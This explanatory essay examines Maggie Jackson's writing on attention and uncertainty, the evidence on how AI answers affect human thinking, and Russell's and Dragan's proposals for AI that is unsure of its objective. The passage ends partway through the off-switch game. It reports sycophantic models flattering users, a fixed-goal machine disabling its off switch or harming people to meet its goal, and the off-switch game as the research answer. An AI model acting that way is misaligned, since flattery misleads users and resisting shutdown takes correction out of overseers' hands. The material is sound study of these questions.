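# Maggie Jackson on Attention, Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence

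## What Jackson means by attention and uncertainty

Maggie Jackson is an American journalist who has written since the 1990s about how technology affects the way people think and live together. A former columnist for the *Boston Globe*, she has published three books that she calls a trilogy: *What's Happening to Home* (2002), on home life in the digital age; *Distracted* (2008, with a new edition in 2018), on attention; and *Uncertain* (2023), on the value of being unsure. Her recent writing on artificial intelligence is based on the ideas in the second and third books.

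### Attention in *Distracted*

Jackson uses "attention" to mean the capacity to select, hold and direct mental focus. The premise of *Distracted* is that "the way we live is eroding our capacity for deep, sustained, perceptive attention". When the magazine *Modern Reformation* asked what she meant by "the way we live", Jackson (2013) pointed to near-constant exposure to media and to hopping from one task to the next. People who live this way still take in plenty of facts, but she argues that they are less able to work through a problem slowly enough to turn those facts into knowledge. Close relationships also suffer, because a parent or friend who keeps glancing at a screen is not paying full attention.

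Jackson divides attention into three kinds, which she takes from neuroscience. Awareness is wakefulness to one's surroundings, focus is a spotlight of the mind, and executive attention covers planning, evaluating and judging. A surgeon in the middle of an operation needs awareness to notice a change at the edge of the field, focus to concentrate on the tissue under the knife, and executive attention to judge whether the plan still makes sense. Jackson says that people are born to react to whatever is new, and that someone who reacts to every beep and headline undercuts their ability to plan and assess.

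According to the publisher's announcement in Medical Xpress' *Unable to focus?* (2008), Jackson begins her story in the late nineteenth century, when the telegraph, the railway and the steamship changed people's sense of time and distance. The first edition's subtitle refers to a "coming dark age", by which she means a period when a society keeps inventing things but forgets much of what it knew. Her interviewer at *Modern Reformation* objected that people had voiced the same fears about Gutenberg. She granted that every technology has drawbacks and benefits, and that Plato had already worried about what writing would do to memory, but replied that the present drawbacks still need examining. That is a fair reply, but she still needs evidence that the present loss is real.

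Much of the evidence in *Distracted*, Jackson's 2008 essay for journalists in Nieman Reports, comes from Gloria Mark, a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine, who studies interruptions at work. Mark and other researchers found that office workers changed tasks every three minutes on average, took nearly 25 minutes to return to a task after an interruption, and interrupted themselves half of the time. Jackson also cited a new national exam in which only half of college students could judge a website's objectivity, and a study for the Associated Press in which ethnographers tracked 18 young adults for days and found them snacking on headlines, almost always while doing something else. None of this can show a decline. The exam had no earlier scores for comparison, and a single study of 18 people can't show how an earlier generation took in the news.

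Mark told Cara Capuano on the university's podcast that people spend the 25 minutes working on other projects, for about ten and a half minutes each, before they return to the first one. The figure is therefore not a measure of how long they struggle to get their concentration back. Mark does think that after each switch, thoughts about the last thing interfere with the next.

Publishers Weekly's 2008 review of *Distracted* praised the book as a "well-researched account" but complained that the research was "largely mired in the previous century" and that the parallel between telegraph romances and online dating was weak.

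In her preface to the 2018 edition, Jackson focuses on the phone. She cites laboratory work finding that the mere presence of a person's own phone, even silent and untouched, weakens concentration, an effect the scientist Adrian Ward calls "brain drain". Most of the people affected insist afterwards that the phone made no difference. She accuses technology companies of designing for compulsion, and notes that people had begun to ask assistants such as Alexa whom to date. She thinks temporarily giving up media rarely has a lasting effect. In one experiment with a thousand students from ten countries, most could not last 24 hours without it. Her daughter's school, alarmed at what pupils did with their new laptops, installed a blocking program called "Self-Control". Her daughter, then eleven, pointed out that this was not really self-control. Jackson agrees, and describes attention as a skill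 that people have to practise.

### Has attention declined?

Mark told Capuano that in 2003 people stayed on any one screen for about two and a half minutes before switching. By 2012 the average was 75 seconds, and in recent years it has been 47. Some of this drop may come from a change in how researchers measured it. In CBS News' *Are attention spans getting shorter (and does it matter)?* Mark recalls that the researchers first shadowed people with a stopwatch. Mark, Iqbal and colleagues (2016), in *Neurotics Can't Focus*, instead tracked the online activity of 40 information workers over two working weeks and found a median of 40 seconds. A computer log can record quick glances at an inbox that an observer with a stopwatch could miss. The time people spend on a screen has probably fallen, but it is less certain by how much.

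A person who switches attention often may still be able to sustain it. *Effects of Individual Differences in Blocking Workplace Distractions* (Mark, Czerwinski and Iqbal, 2018) followed 32 information workers who used software to block online distractions for a week. The workers rated their focus and productivity significantly higher, though they knew what the software was for, so expectation may have raised their ratings. Still, if they could focus better within a week of blocking some websites, they had probably not lost much of their ability to focus.

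The most useful evidence on the ability to pay attention comes from the d2 Test of Attention, an old pen-and-paper exercise. People work along rows of the letters "d" and "p" and cross out every "d" with exactly two dashes. They have 20 seconds per row, and the whole test takes eight to ten minutes. In *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?*, Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2023) combined results from 1990 to 2021, covering 287 samples and 21,291 people in 32 countries, to see whether average scores changed with the year of testing. (The Flynn effect is the rise in intelligence test scores from one generation to the next.) Adults' concentration scores, meaning correct marks minus wrong ones, rose. Children's did not change significantly, but children made more errors over time, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more impulsive test-taking.

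The evidence for the adult gain is weak. Year of testing accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation between adult samples. The trend was no longer statistically significant when Andrzejewski and colleagues used a robust regression, which gives outlying samples less weight, or when they looked only at German-speaking countries. The same was true of the rise in children's errors. Their findings therefore do not firmly establish that adults concentrate better than they did in 1990. But if modern life had worn down the basic capacity to concentrate, adults' scores should have fallen over three decades that included the arrival of the web and the smartphone, and they did not. Nor were adults' scores significantly lower where a larger share of a country's population used the internet, though that is a crude measure of how people live.

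The d2 test doesn't address part of Jackson's case. It lasts ten minutes, and someone else sets the task, whereas she worries about who will stay with a hard book or a troubled friend for a whole evening when something easier is within reach. A narrower version of her thesis still holds, that adults can concentrate but seldom do so for long at a screen because of their habits and surroundings. This is more hopeful than the claim that the capacity itself has eroded, because habits and surroundings are easier to change.

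### What *Uncertain* means by uncertainty

In *My 3 Greatest Revelations*, Jackson (2023) recalls that she originally planned a book on the kinds of thinking that a hurried and fragmented age needs, with only the first chapter about uncertainty. She thought uncertainty was merely a preface to good thinking, something to get rid of as fast as possible on the way to an answer, until newer research changed her mind.

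For her research, Jackson visited operating rooms in Toronto with Carol-Anne Moulton, a surgeon who studies surgical judgement. In The Nocturnists' *The Power of Pausing in Uncertainty with Maggie Jackson* (2024), a podcast for clinicians, Jackson reads out an account of what she saw. Near the end of a five-hour operation to remove half of a cancerous liver, a senior surgeon kept hurrying a junior colleague along. He cut through a structure as though it were routine, then saw bile duct where he did not expect any and called out "hold it". He suspected that a minute earlier he had severed the duct's main stem, an error surgeons are never supposed to make. He had in fact cut a harmless blood vessel, a few millimetres off target.

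The surgeon stopped because he became uncertain in Jackson's sense, meaning he recognized that he had reached the limits of his knowledge. While he took the vessel for his target and suspected nothing, he was merely ignorant. Over lunch he admitted to Moulton that he had not felt comfortable, so the doubt may have come earlier, in which case he kept operating despite it. Jackson accepts that people evolved to want answers and says she is not recommending limbo. The surgeon was not being indecisive when he stopped, since he paused to find out which structure was which and then went on.

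Jackson also distinguishes probability from uncertainty as a state of mind. A surgeon can know how often an operation injures a bile duct and still feel no doubt about the tissue in front of him. Jackson calls such chances aleatory uncertainty, meaning what people cannot know and can only estimate with models. She reserves the term "epistemic uncertainty" for the state of mind. Statisticians use that term more broadly, for any uncertainty that more information could reduce, whether or not anyone is aware of it. The difference matters when she discusses machines, for which uncertainty is a spread of probabilities over possibilities.

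### Good stress and fear

Fear is harder to separate from uncertainty. In *Maggie Jackson*, a Sounds True podcast interview, Jackson says that when she asks an audience for one word that goes with uncertainty, the first answer is almost always "anxiety".

Jackson's explanation starts from the idea that people get through the day by expecting things, such as that the bathroom will be where it was yesterday. When the surgeon saw bile duct where he didn't expect it, he experienced what neuroscientists call a prediction error. Such an error sets off a stress response in which the heart may race and cortisol, a stress hormone, may rise. Jackson, citing the neuroscientist Jacqueline Gottlieb among others, says that the same response improves working memory and makes the brain more receptive to new data. She therefore calls uncertainty "mostly good stress" and a form of wakefulness. In fear, by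 contrast, she says the brain's higher networks begin to shut down.

Jackson's distinction between uncertainty and fear is less clear than she makes it. She describes uncertainty itself as a stress response, so the presence of stress cannot distinguish it from fear. The amount of stress might, or how a person interprets it; she mentions studies in which people performed better once they knew that their stress was equipping them to perform. She also says in one place that focus widens under uncertainty and in another that it sharpens, which would help a surgeon in quite different ways. *Navigating uncertainty in patient care* (Boemeke, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed emergency medicine residents in Brazil, starts from the opposite expectation, that uncertainty and stress can impair decisions.

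As clinical evidence, Jackson cites a University of Washington study in which doctors were interviewed after their shifts. They reported that when they had been unsure, they had also been more attentive and had thought ahead more deliberately about the resources they might need. Her description fits the work of Jonathan Ilgen, an emergency physician there. Such interviews can show that doctors report doubt and alertness together, but not that the doubt caused the alertness, since a puzzling and dangerous case could cause both. They also do not measure whether patients fared better.

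Ilgen (2021), in *Comfort with uncertainty in medical professionals*, is also more cautious than Jackson about which attitude to uncertainty is desirable. A doctor who is comfortable with not knowing may keep working on a problem instead of settling on an answer too early, but may also have stopped watching for trouble. Ilgen writes that teachers of medicine want trainees to have the right amount of comfort, which has proved hard to define.

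### Tolerance of uncertainty

Tolerance of uncertainty is the tendency to treat the unknown more as a challenge than a threat. The idea goes back to the psychologist Else Frenkel-Brunswik, who was trying after the Second World War to find out what sort of person follows authoritarian leaders. Jackson calls this tolerance a personality trait, like shyness, but one that changes with the situation and that people can train. People who are tired or overloaded, as a surgeon almost five hours into an operation may be, tend to seize on any answer, which psychologists call a need for closure.

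The training uses everyday situations. A therapist may tell an anxious patient to order an unfamiliar dish, and researchers in Ohio have asked young adults to answer the phone without checking who is calling. Jackson told the Templeton Ideas Podcast that some patients predict how something they dread, such as a first date, will go, and then do it to see what happens.

She links tolerance of uncertainty to many good outcomes. Health workers who see uncertainty as a threat order more tests and suffer more burnout, she told Sounds True, and people with low tolerance were more likely to respond to the acute phase of COVID with denial, avoidance and substance abuse. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since exhaustion may make doubt unbearable. Experience may also matter more than temperament. In *‘I was a bit hasty … I was a young resident!’*, a qualitative study of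 doctors in training, the more experienced participants had grown more comfortable with uncertainty, mainly because they had seen more cases and could recognise the key features of a situation. Ilgen objects to the word "tolerance" because researchers have used it to mean a fixed trait, without considering the setting or what the doctor has already seen.

Training offers better evidence about cause because researchers can decide who receives it. Jackson describes it as a successful treatment for severe anxiety, but she also describes the exercises as a sort of exposure therapy, and patients may improve simply because they face what they dread. Even if training makes patients less anxious, it may not improve their judgment in hard cases.

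### Two kinds of expert

Friends told Jackson that they would never want a surgeon who was unsure. She replies by distinguishing routine from adaptive expertise. Routine experts have put in thousands of hours and can immediately match a cue to a known solution, such as recognizing that chest pain probably points to the heart. They are very good at familiar cases but tend to apply the same solutions to unfamiliar ones. Adaptive experts have the same knowledge but slow down when something does not fit. Jackson says that, on average, they spend longer than even novices diagnosing a new and complex problem. They consider more explanations and test them, often within a few minutes, and they take on harder cases over their careers.

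The surgeon in Toronto was working by routine until he called a halt. "You take pride in being quick," Moulton told him, and he agreed. But his routine knowledge also helped rescue him, because he needed to know the anatomy to recognize a glimpse of bile duct. Jackson does not dispute the value of such knowledge. When she was asked on the Templeton Ideas Podcast to choose between a fast veteran and a hesitant novice, she picked neither and asked for a surgeon with great expertise who still has a beginner's mind.

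Emily Silverman, host of The Nocturnists, raised a 2003 experiment that Jackson uses in the book. Anaesthetists in a simulation laboratory at Harvard faced a patient whose oxygen was falling because of a blocked breathing tube. Most scrambled, but the few who slowed down and considered alternatives saved the patient. The simulation improves on interviews because the doctors faced a set problem and the experimenters could see who solved it. As Silverman describes it, however, nobody told some of the doctors to pause and others to hurry. The best anaesthetists may have been able to slow down because they were more skilled, in which case teaching a weaker colleague to pause would help less than the story suggests.

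The two kinds of expert differ in their attitude to knowledge. In Jackson's images, people who cannot bear uncertainty treat what they know as a rock to hold and defend, while people who can bear it treat knowledge as a tapestry that they keep reweaving and that is strong because it can change. She thinks this attitude is compatible with conviction, and names Martin Luther King as someone who had both conviction and humility.

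Humility here means epistemic humility, or recognizing that one's knowledge is limited and that one may be wrong. Jackson told the Templeton Ideas Podcast that she had not gone deeply into how researchers measure it, so her account is her own interpretation of the people she met. She rejects the dictionary's sense of lowliness and sees humility as strength. The operating room example shows why, because the surgeon had to stop in front of his junior and say that something might be wrong, in a profession that, in Moulton's view, rewards speed.

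His halt shows how Jackson's two subjects are connected. He needed attention to catch that glimpse of duct, and then to keep considering what he had just cut despite the pull to finish a long operation. Uncertainty gave him a reason to keep looking, which a surgeon who felt sure would not have had. The same connection underlies her later worry that AI tools give users an answer before they have had time to be unsure.

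## How AI answers could weaken human thinking

Jackson set out this worry in two short essays for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which asks invited experts what they expect from digital technology. In January 2025, Jackson (2025) considered what AI might do to core human traits over the next decade. A year later, Jackson (2026) turned to how people could stay resilient as AI spreads. Neither essay is a formal argument, but together they contain one:

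1. People prefer ease, because saving energy helped the species survive.
2. Companies build AI products to be effortless and agreeable, because this keeps people using them.
3. Fast answers that look authoritative invite automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it.
4. People who defer do less searching, doubting and problem-solving of their own.
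5. Without that practice, their capacity for it weakens.

In her 2025 essay, Jackson feared that the speed and polish of AI results might undermine discernment. In her 2026 essay, she named complacency as the biggest danger and wrote of people "mostly choosing to take short-cuts". The later claim puts more of the responsibility on users and is easier to test, because researchers can count how many people take the shortcut.

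Many other contributors to the Elon project share her concern, and *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) lists "automated complacency" among the themes drawn from their replies. But this is weak evidence that she is right. Anderson and Rainie call their method a "non-scientific canvassing". They invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 answered at least part of it. People worried about AI may well have been more eager to reply.

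### Fewer clicks

In 2025, Jackson gave the example of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages. She wrote that click-through rates were falling, and took this as a sign that people were spending even less time evaluating what they found.

Six months later, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reported on 900 American adults who had let researchers log their browsing for a month. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1 per cent of the time.

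The summaries probably don't explain all of that gap. Google produced one for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a shop's name wants to visit its website, while someone who asks a question may only want a fact. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem, which Agarwal and Sen ran with 1,000 users over two weeks. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by a third, but did not make users more satisfied.

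The summaries reduce clicking, but clicks are a poor measure of discernment. Jackson herself says that people already tended to take the first result, and opening the top link and believing it takes no more judgement than believing a summary. Her point would be stronger if people who used to compare several pages had stopped doing so, which a count of clicks cannot show.

Research on curiosity offers a better reason to worry about speed. In a *New York Times* essay discussed in Daily Nous' *Philosophy, Brain Studies, and the Value of Curiosity*, the neuroscientist Anne-Laure Le Cunff argues that most learning happens between the question and the answer. She cites an experiment in which people waiting for the answer to an intriguing question were better at remembering unrelated things they came across in the meantime. A reader of Daily Nous objected that it is better to get what you want quickly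 and move on to the next thing. The objection has some force, because a person who gets quick answers may ask more questions, and the experiment doesn't show whether many short waits teach less than a few long ones.

### Agreeable answers

Jackson writes that some popular AI models in 2025 were "50% more sycophantic than humans". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The figure comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It measures only how often replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done, and is an average across 11 models.

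The human answers in the comparison came from professional advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit. These strangers had no friendship to protect, so a comparison with the user's own friends might have produced a smaller gap. Cheng and colleagues also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts in which the community had blamed the writer. The models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of them, which is strikingly often even though the human rate was zero by design.

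Jackson also cites this paper to claim that sycophantic models make people less willing to repair a relationship. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single AI reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28 per cent in the imagined dispute and 10 per cent in the real one. They were also more convinced that they were right.

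Jackson calls the alternative a "neutral" model, but in the imagined dispute the other reply sided with the human consensus that the person was in the wrong. Neither experiment included people who consulted no AI, so the flattering replies may have lowered people's willingness to make amends, or the critical ones may have raised it. The experiments also measured what people said they intended to do after one exchange, which may differ from what they do.

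Of Jackson's claims, these experiments most strongly support her explanation of why AI products are agreeable. Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to return to it, so a company that trains its models on users' ratings has a reason to keep them agreeable. In the work she cites, the imagined dispute comes closest to testing automation bias. An AI reply that contradicted most human readers, compared with one that agreed with them, moved people's judgement by about two points on a seven-point scale.

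Mishra and Henriksen (2025), in *The Curiosity Paradox*, connect sycophancy to Jackson's larger subject, the ability to bear not knowing. They distinguish curiosity that enjoys exploring from curiosity that feels like an itch and stops at the first plausible answer. A fluent, approving chatbot satisfies the second kind very well, and they fear that people who use one will come to expect every question to end that way. Their account of how this habit could form is plausible, but they offer it as theory and have not tested it.

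### When the tool is taken away

To show that people lose an ability, researchers have to test them without AI. Jackson relies here on an essay-writing experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups to write essays over three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tool. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. They also struggled to quote essays they had written minutes earlier. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT.

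In Jackson's summary, the students produced "homogenous, middle-of-the-road prose that they didn't really remember or value". Her point about memory is fair. But Kosmyna and colleagues found that essays resembled each other within every group, including the one without tools. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in their *Comment on* the study that the interviewers asked about authorship, which is different from value.

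Stanković and colleagues have more serious complaints. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants, and they found that the paper contradicts itself about the direction of one result from the fourth session. The search-engine users could also quote their essays just as well as the people who had no tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any outside help impairs thinking. Kosmyna's team calls the work preliminary on its project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

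Even if every result held up, the experiment would mostly show that people who let ChatGPT write don't do the work of writing, so it is hardly surprising that they can't remember sentences they didn't compose. Only the fourth session bears on lasting harm. In that session, the former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity when they wrote alone, but they had not written unaided earlier in the study, so there was no baseline for measuring a decline.

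A larger experiment found that AI helped. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, taken without tools, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking during the test explains about a fifth of this lead. A week later, in a session where nobody broke the rules, the lead was 3.9 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The essays written with AI were no more alike than those written without it.

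Contractor and Reyes also counted shortcuts directly by reading the chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 61 per cent only worked alongside it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9 per cent only had it do the work, and 27 per cent did both. The 9 per cent, a handful of people, handed in highly rated essays but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Most of these students did not take the shortcut, but they knew that a test was coming and were competing for cash prizes.

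In the experiment behind *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by contrast, only 27 per cent of participants said they had used AI for hints or clarification, and most had asked it for solutions. Those who asked for solutions later solved fewer problems on their own than any other group, and did worse than they had before using AI. They also skipped more problems. This is close to what Jackson fears, because skipping a problem means giving up when an answer doesn't come at once. But participants chose how to use AI, so those already losing interest may have been more likely both to ask for solutions and to give up.

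Students outside the laboratory can also study less. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Contractor and Reyes could not have seen this effect, because their students had a fixed session and most used the full time.

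Jackson also writes that frequent AI users often score lower on tests of critical thinking, but she doesn't name a study. A correlation like this can't show which came first, because people who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of 299 science and engineering students, raises the possibility of a cycle in which delegating work weakens a skill, which leads to more delegating. Jackson expects users to grow more intentional as a technology matures, but students in the survey with more experience of AI were not reliably more reflective about it.

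### Trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials have also tested AI tutors in classrooms, with widely varying results. The clearest success was in Sierra Leone, where Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. Half the classrooms used Google's Gemini tutor in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to lift a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong gained most. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm wrote and ran the exams.

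*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, which offered an AI tutor called Khanmigo. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research predicts for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

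An AI that only gives answers can harm learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. At university level, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from tools that instructors had designed.

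The way students used the tutors may explain part of the difference. In Sierra Leone the teacher introduced each lesson, put students in pairs with Gemini and then led a discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2 per cent. Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the share of students' questions that merely sought a solution fell from 25 to 10 per cent over the trial. Khanmigo also withheld answers, but this does not by itself make students think, and for most of the trial they had to open the chat themselves and seldom did. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

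Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, whereas the comparison students had small-group teaching and other maths software in Tennessee, so an AI tutor had less to add there. The Sierra Leone trial also combined Gemini with teacher-designed lessons and pair work, so the AI alone may not explain the gain.

Experiments that give everyone the same AI and vary only how people use it provide better evidence that the way people use AI matters. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, that steered some learners towards working with the AI instead of handing it the task. In four, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference to what people learned.

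This supports a conditional version of Jackson's argument, in which people learn less when AI does the work for them and can learn more when it leaves the work to them. The Tennessee students fit her argument less well. They were complacent, as she would predict, but they mostly ignored the machine rather than deferring to it.

### Losing skill and losing invention

In the 2025 essay, Jackson warns that people risk weakening their capacity for "in-depth problem-solving and cutting-edge invention". She treats these as one loss, but a society could invent more while its members become less able to solve problems alone.

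AI is already helping to invent new methods in mathematics. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice.

A result like this is evidence against the fear that discoveries will dwindle as people rely on AI. It doesn't show whether mathematicians who rely on such systems get better or worse at solving problems themselves. The number of known theorems could grow while fewer people are able to discover or even follow one.

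There is more support for the narrower worry that people who use AI come up with less varied ideas. *PAUSE* describes a study in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used a simple image search or no tool at all. The Midjourney users also often copied elements from the AI's pictures. Contractor and Reyes cite similar findings for brainstorming, though not for their own students' essays.

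Jackson writes that she does not oppose "the wonders of an extended mind". She notes that people have used mental aids since stone tablets, and says that no technological outcome is inevitable. She is encouraged that universities are returning to oral and handwritten exams. But if a tool can be part of someone's mind, it is less obvious why their unaided ability matters, since a driver who can't find the way without a phone still arrives with one.

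Her best answer is that AI may dull people's judgement in "new, unexpected situations", where a person has to notice that the usual answer doesn't fit. The surgeon in Toronto might have felt no alarm if he had always let software identify each structure. The maths scores from Sierra Leone and Tennessee can't show whether AI weakens this alertness, because a student can do well on a maths test and still fail to notice when an AI's confident-sounding answer is wrong.

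## AI that is unsure of its aims

Jackson also objects to the way engineers have designed AI from the start. In her 2025 essay, she writes that the field's founders defined intelligence as achieving one's goals, and so built machines to pursue their aims "with as little human interference as possible". She argues that a machine that pursues a goal by any means it can will treat a person who gets in the way as an obstacle. She also thinks it sets its users a bad example by modelling a kind of thinking that favours snap judgements and a single point of view over pausing or even failing.

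Her history is sound. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a classic AI textbook, gives much the same account in *If We Succeed* (2022). He traces the definition from Aristotle to twentieth-century economics. AI researchers then turned it into what he calls the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell thinks this is "a perfectly reasonable definition of intelligence" for humans but was a mistake for machines, because people can't state their goals completely enough to hand them over.

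Jackson also blames the definition for a culture fixated on speed and measurable returns. She cites no study showing that people pick up such habits from goal-driven machines, so this half of her criticism is a guess. On the Templeton Ideas Podcast, she mentioned self-driving cars that go wrong because of a sticker on a stop sign. This is a poor example because a car could misread the sign whatever its goal was.

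In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 Mindscape podcast interview, Russell imagines asking a very capable machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The simplest way is to get rid of the people who produce it. If the instruction also forbids killing anyone, the machine could spend decades persuading people not to have children. Each correction leaves another harmful method available, and a machine with a fixed objective has no reason to check whether people object.

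### Leaving the objective open

Jackson reports Russell's alternative in *Uncertain* and in *AI and Uncertainty*, a May 2024 Skeptic essay that she adapted from the book. One winter evening in 2014, Russell was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve the quality of human experience. He concluded that, because no machine can fully know what people want, designers should stop assuming that a machine has "a fixed objective that is perfectly known".

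Under Russell's proposal, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, by which he means people's views about how the future should go. It starts out unsure what those preferences are and treats what people do as evidence about them, including giving commands, making requests and doing nothing. He and his colleagues express this as an "assistance game", in which a person and a machine share a score but only the person knows how the scoring works.

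The machine in an assistance game still tries to maximize its expected score. Russell has moved the goals from the machine to the person but kept the idea that intelligence means achieving them. His proposal therefore answers Jackson's complaint that machines treat people as obstacles. It does less to answer her complaint about outcome-driven thinking, because the machine is still as driven by outcomes as before.

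### The robot arm and the mug

Jackson's main example comes from the laboratory of Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley. Dragan showed her two videos. In the first, a robot arm carries a coffee mug several feet above a table. A graduate student named Ellis, who in the scenario is fond of the mug and fears it will break if dropped, pushes the arm down. The arm gives way, but when he lets go it springs back to its original height. In the second video, he pushes once and steps back, and the arm carries the mug the rest of the way a few inches above the table.

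*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) presents the research behind the example. The robot scores each possible path by features such as the mug's height, its tilt and the length of the path. Each feature has a weight, and together the weights make up the robot's objective. The first robot treats a push as a disturbance. It yields like a spring, but its weights stay the same, so the high path still scores best once Ellis lets go. The second robot uses the push as information, shifting its weights towards values that would favour the path Ellis is pushing it onto, and then replans the rest of the journey. Because its weights have changed, it will also stay low over a second table that nobody has pushed it towards.

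Losey and colleagues had ten people correct both kinds of robot. The tasks were to keep a cup upright, carry it lower and steer it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the other robot. Jackson quotes one participant as saying that the robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". She leaves out that participants found the learning robot no easier to predict. The sample was small and technically trained, and the experimenters had shown everyone which path to aim for, so nobody had to work out their own preference.

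A push can also mislead the robot, because someone who presses the arm down may tilt the cup by accident. A robot that learns from every part of the push will then learn to tilt the cup. In a second experiment, with twelve people, Losey and colleagues tested a version that updated only the feature the push had changed most. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction and learned better when both height and tilt needed fixing, but when only the height was wrong, it ended up with a less accurate estimate of the right height.

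The learning robot was less uncertain than Jackson's account suggests. It kept one best estimate of the weights and revised it, whereas a robot that fully represented its uncertainty would keep a range of possible weights with a probability for each. Losey and colleagues derived their method as an approximation of that calculation, and it did almost as well in simulations. The two videos are good evidence for giving a robot an objective that people can revise, but they don't show that the robot needs to keep track of how unsure it is.

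### Doubt about the world and doubt about the goal

AI researchers were building uncertainty into machines long before Russell's evening on the Metro. Jackson credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who in the 1980s turned to Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. Pearl's methods let a machine weigh its actions against many possible states of the world. A robot built this way could estimate how likely the mug is to slip, or how likely Ellis is to push again, and plan for both. It would still carry the mug high, because its uncertainty is only about the world. Russell notes that the field accepted this uncertainty but "continued to assume perfect knowledge of the objective".

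Uncertainty about the objective makes no difference unless the machine can learn more. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to Ellis wanting the mug high or low. If it can never learn which is right, it may as well average the two possibilities and pursue the result like any other fixed goal. If it can receive evidence, such as a push or a hand reaching for the off switch, its best plan may be to stay open to correction.

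### The off-switch game

Jackson writes that a machine unsure of its aims "likely will be open to being shut down" and cites preliminary studies, but she does not explain the reasoning. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, gives the mathematical argument.

Even without a survival instinct, a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch because, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". To address this problem, they use a game in which a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the action is.

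For example, suppose the robot estimates that the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth -20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

The robot does best to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

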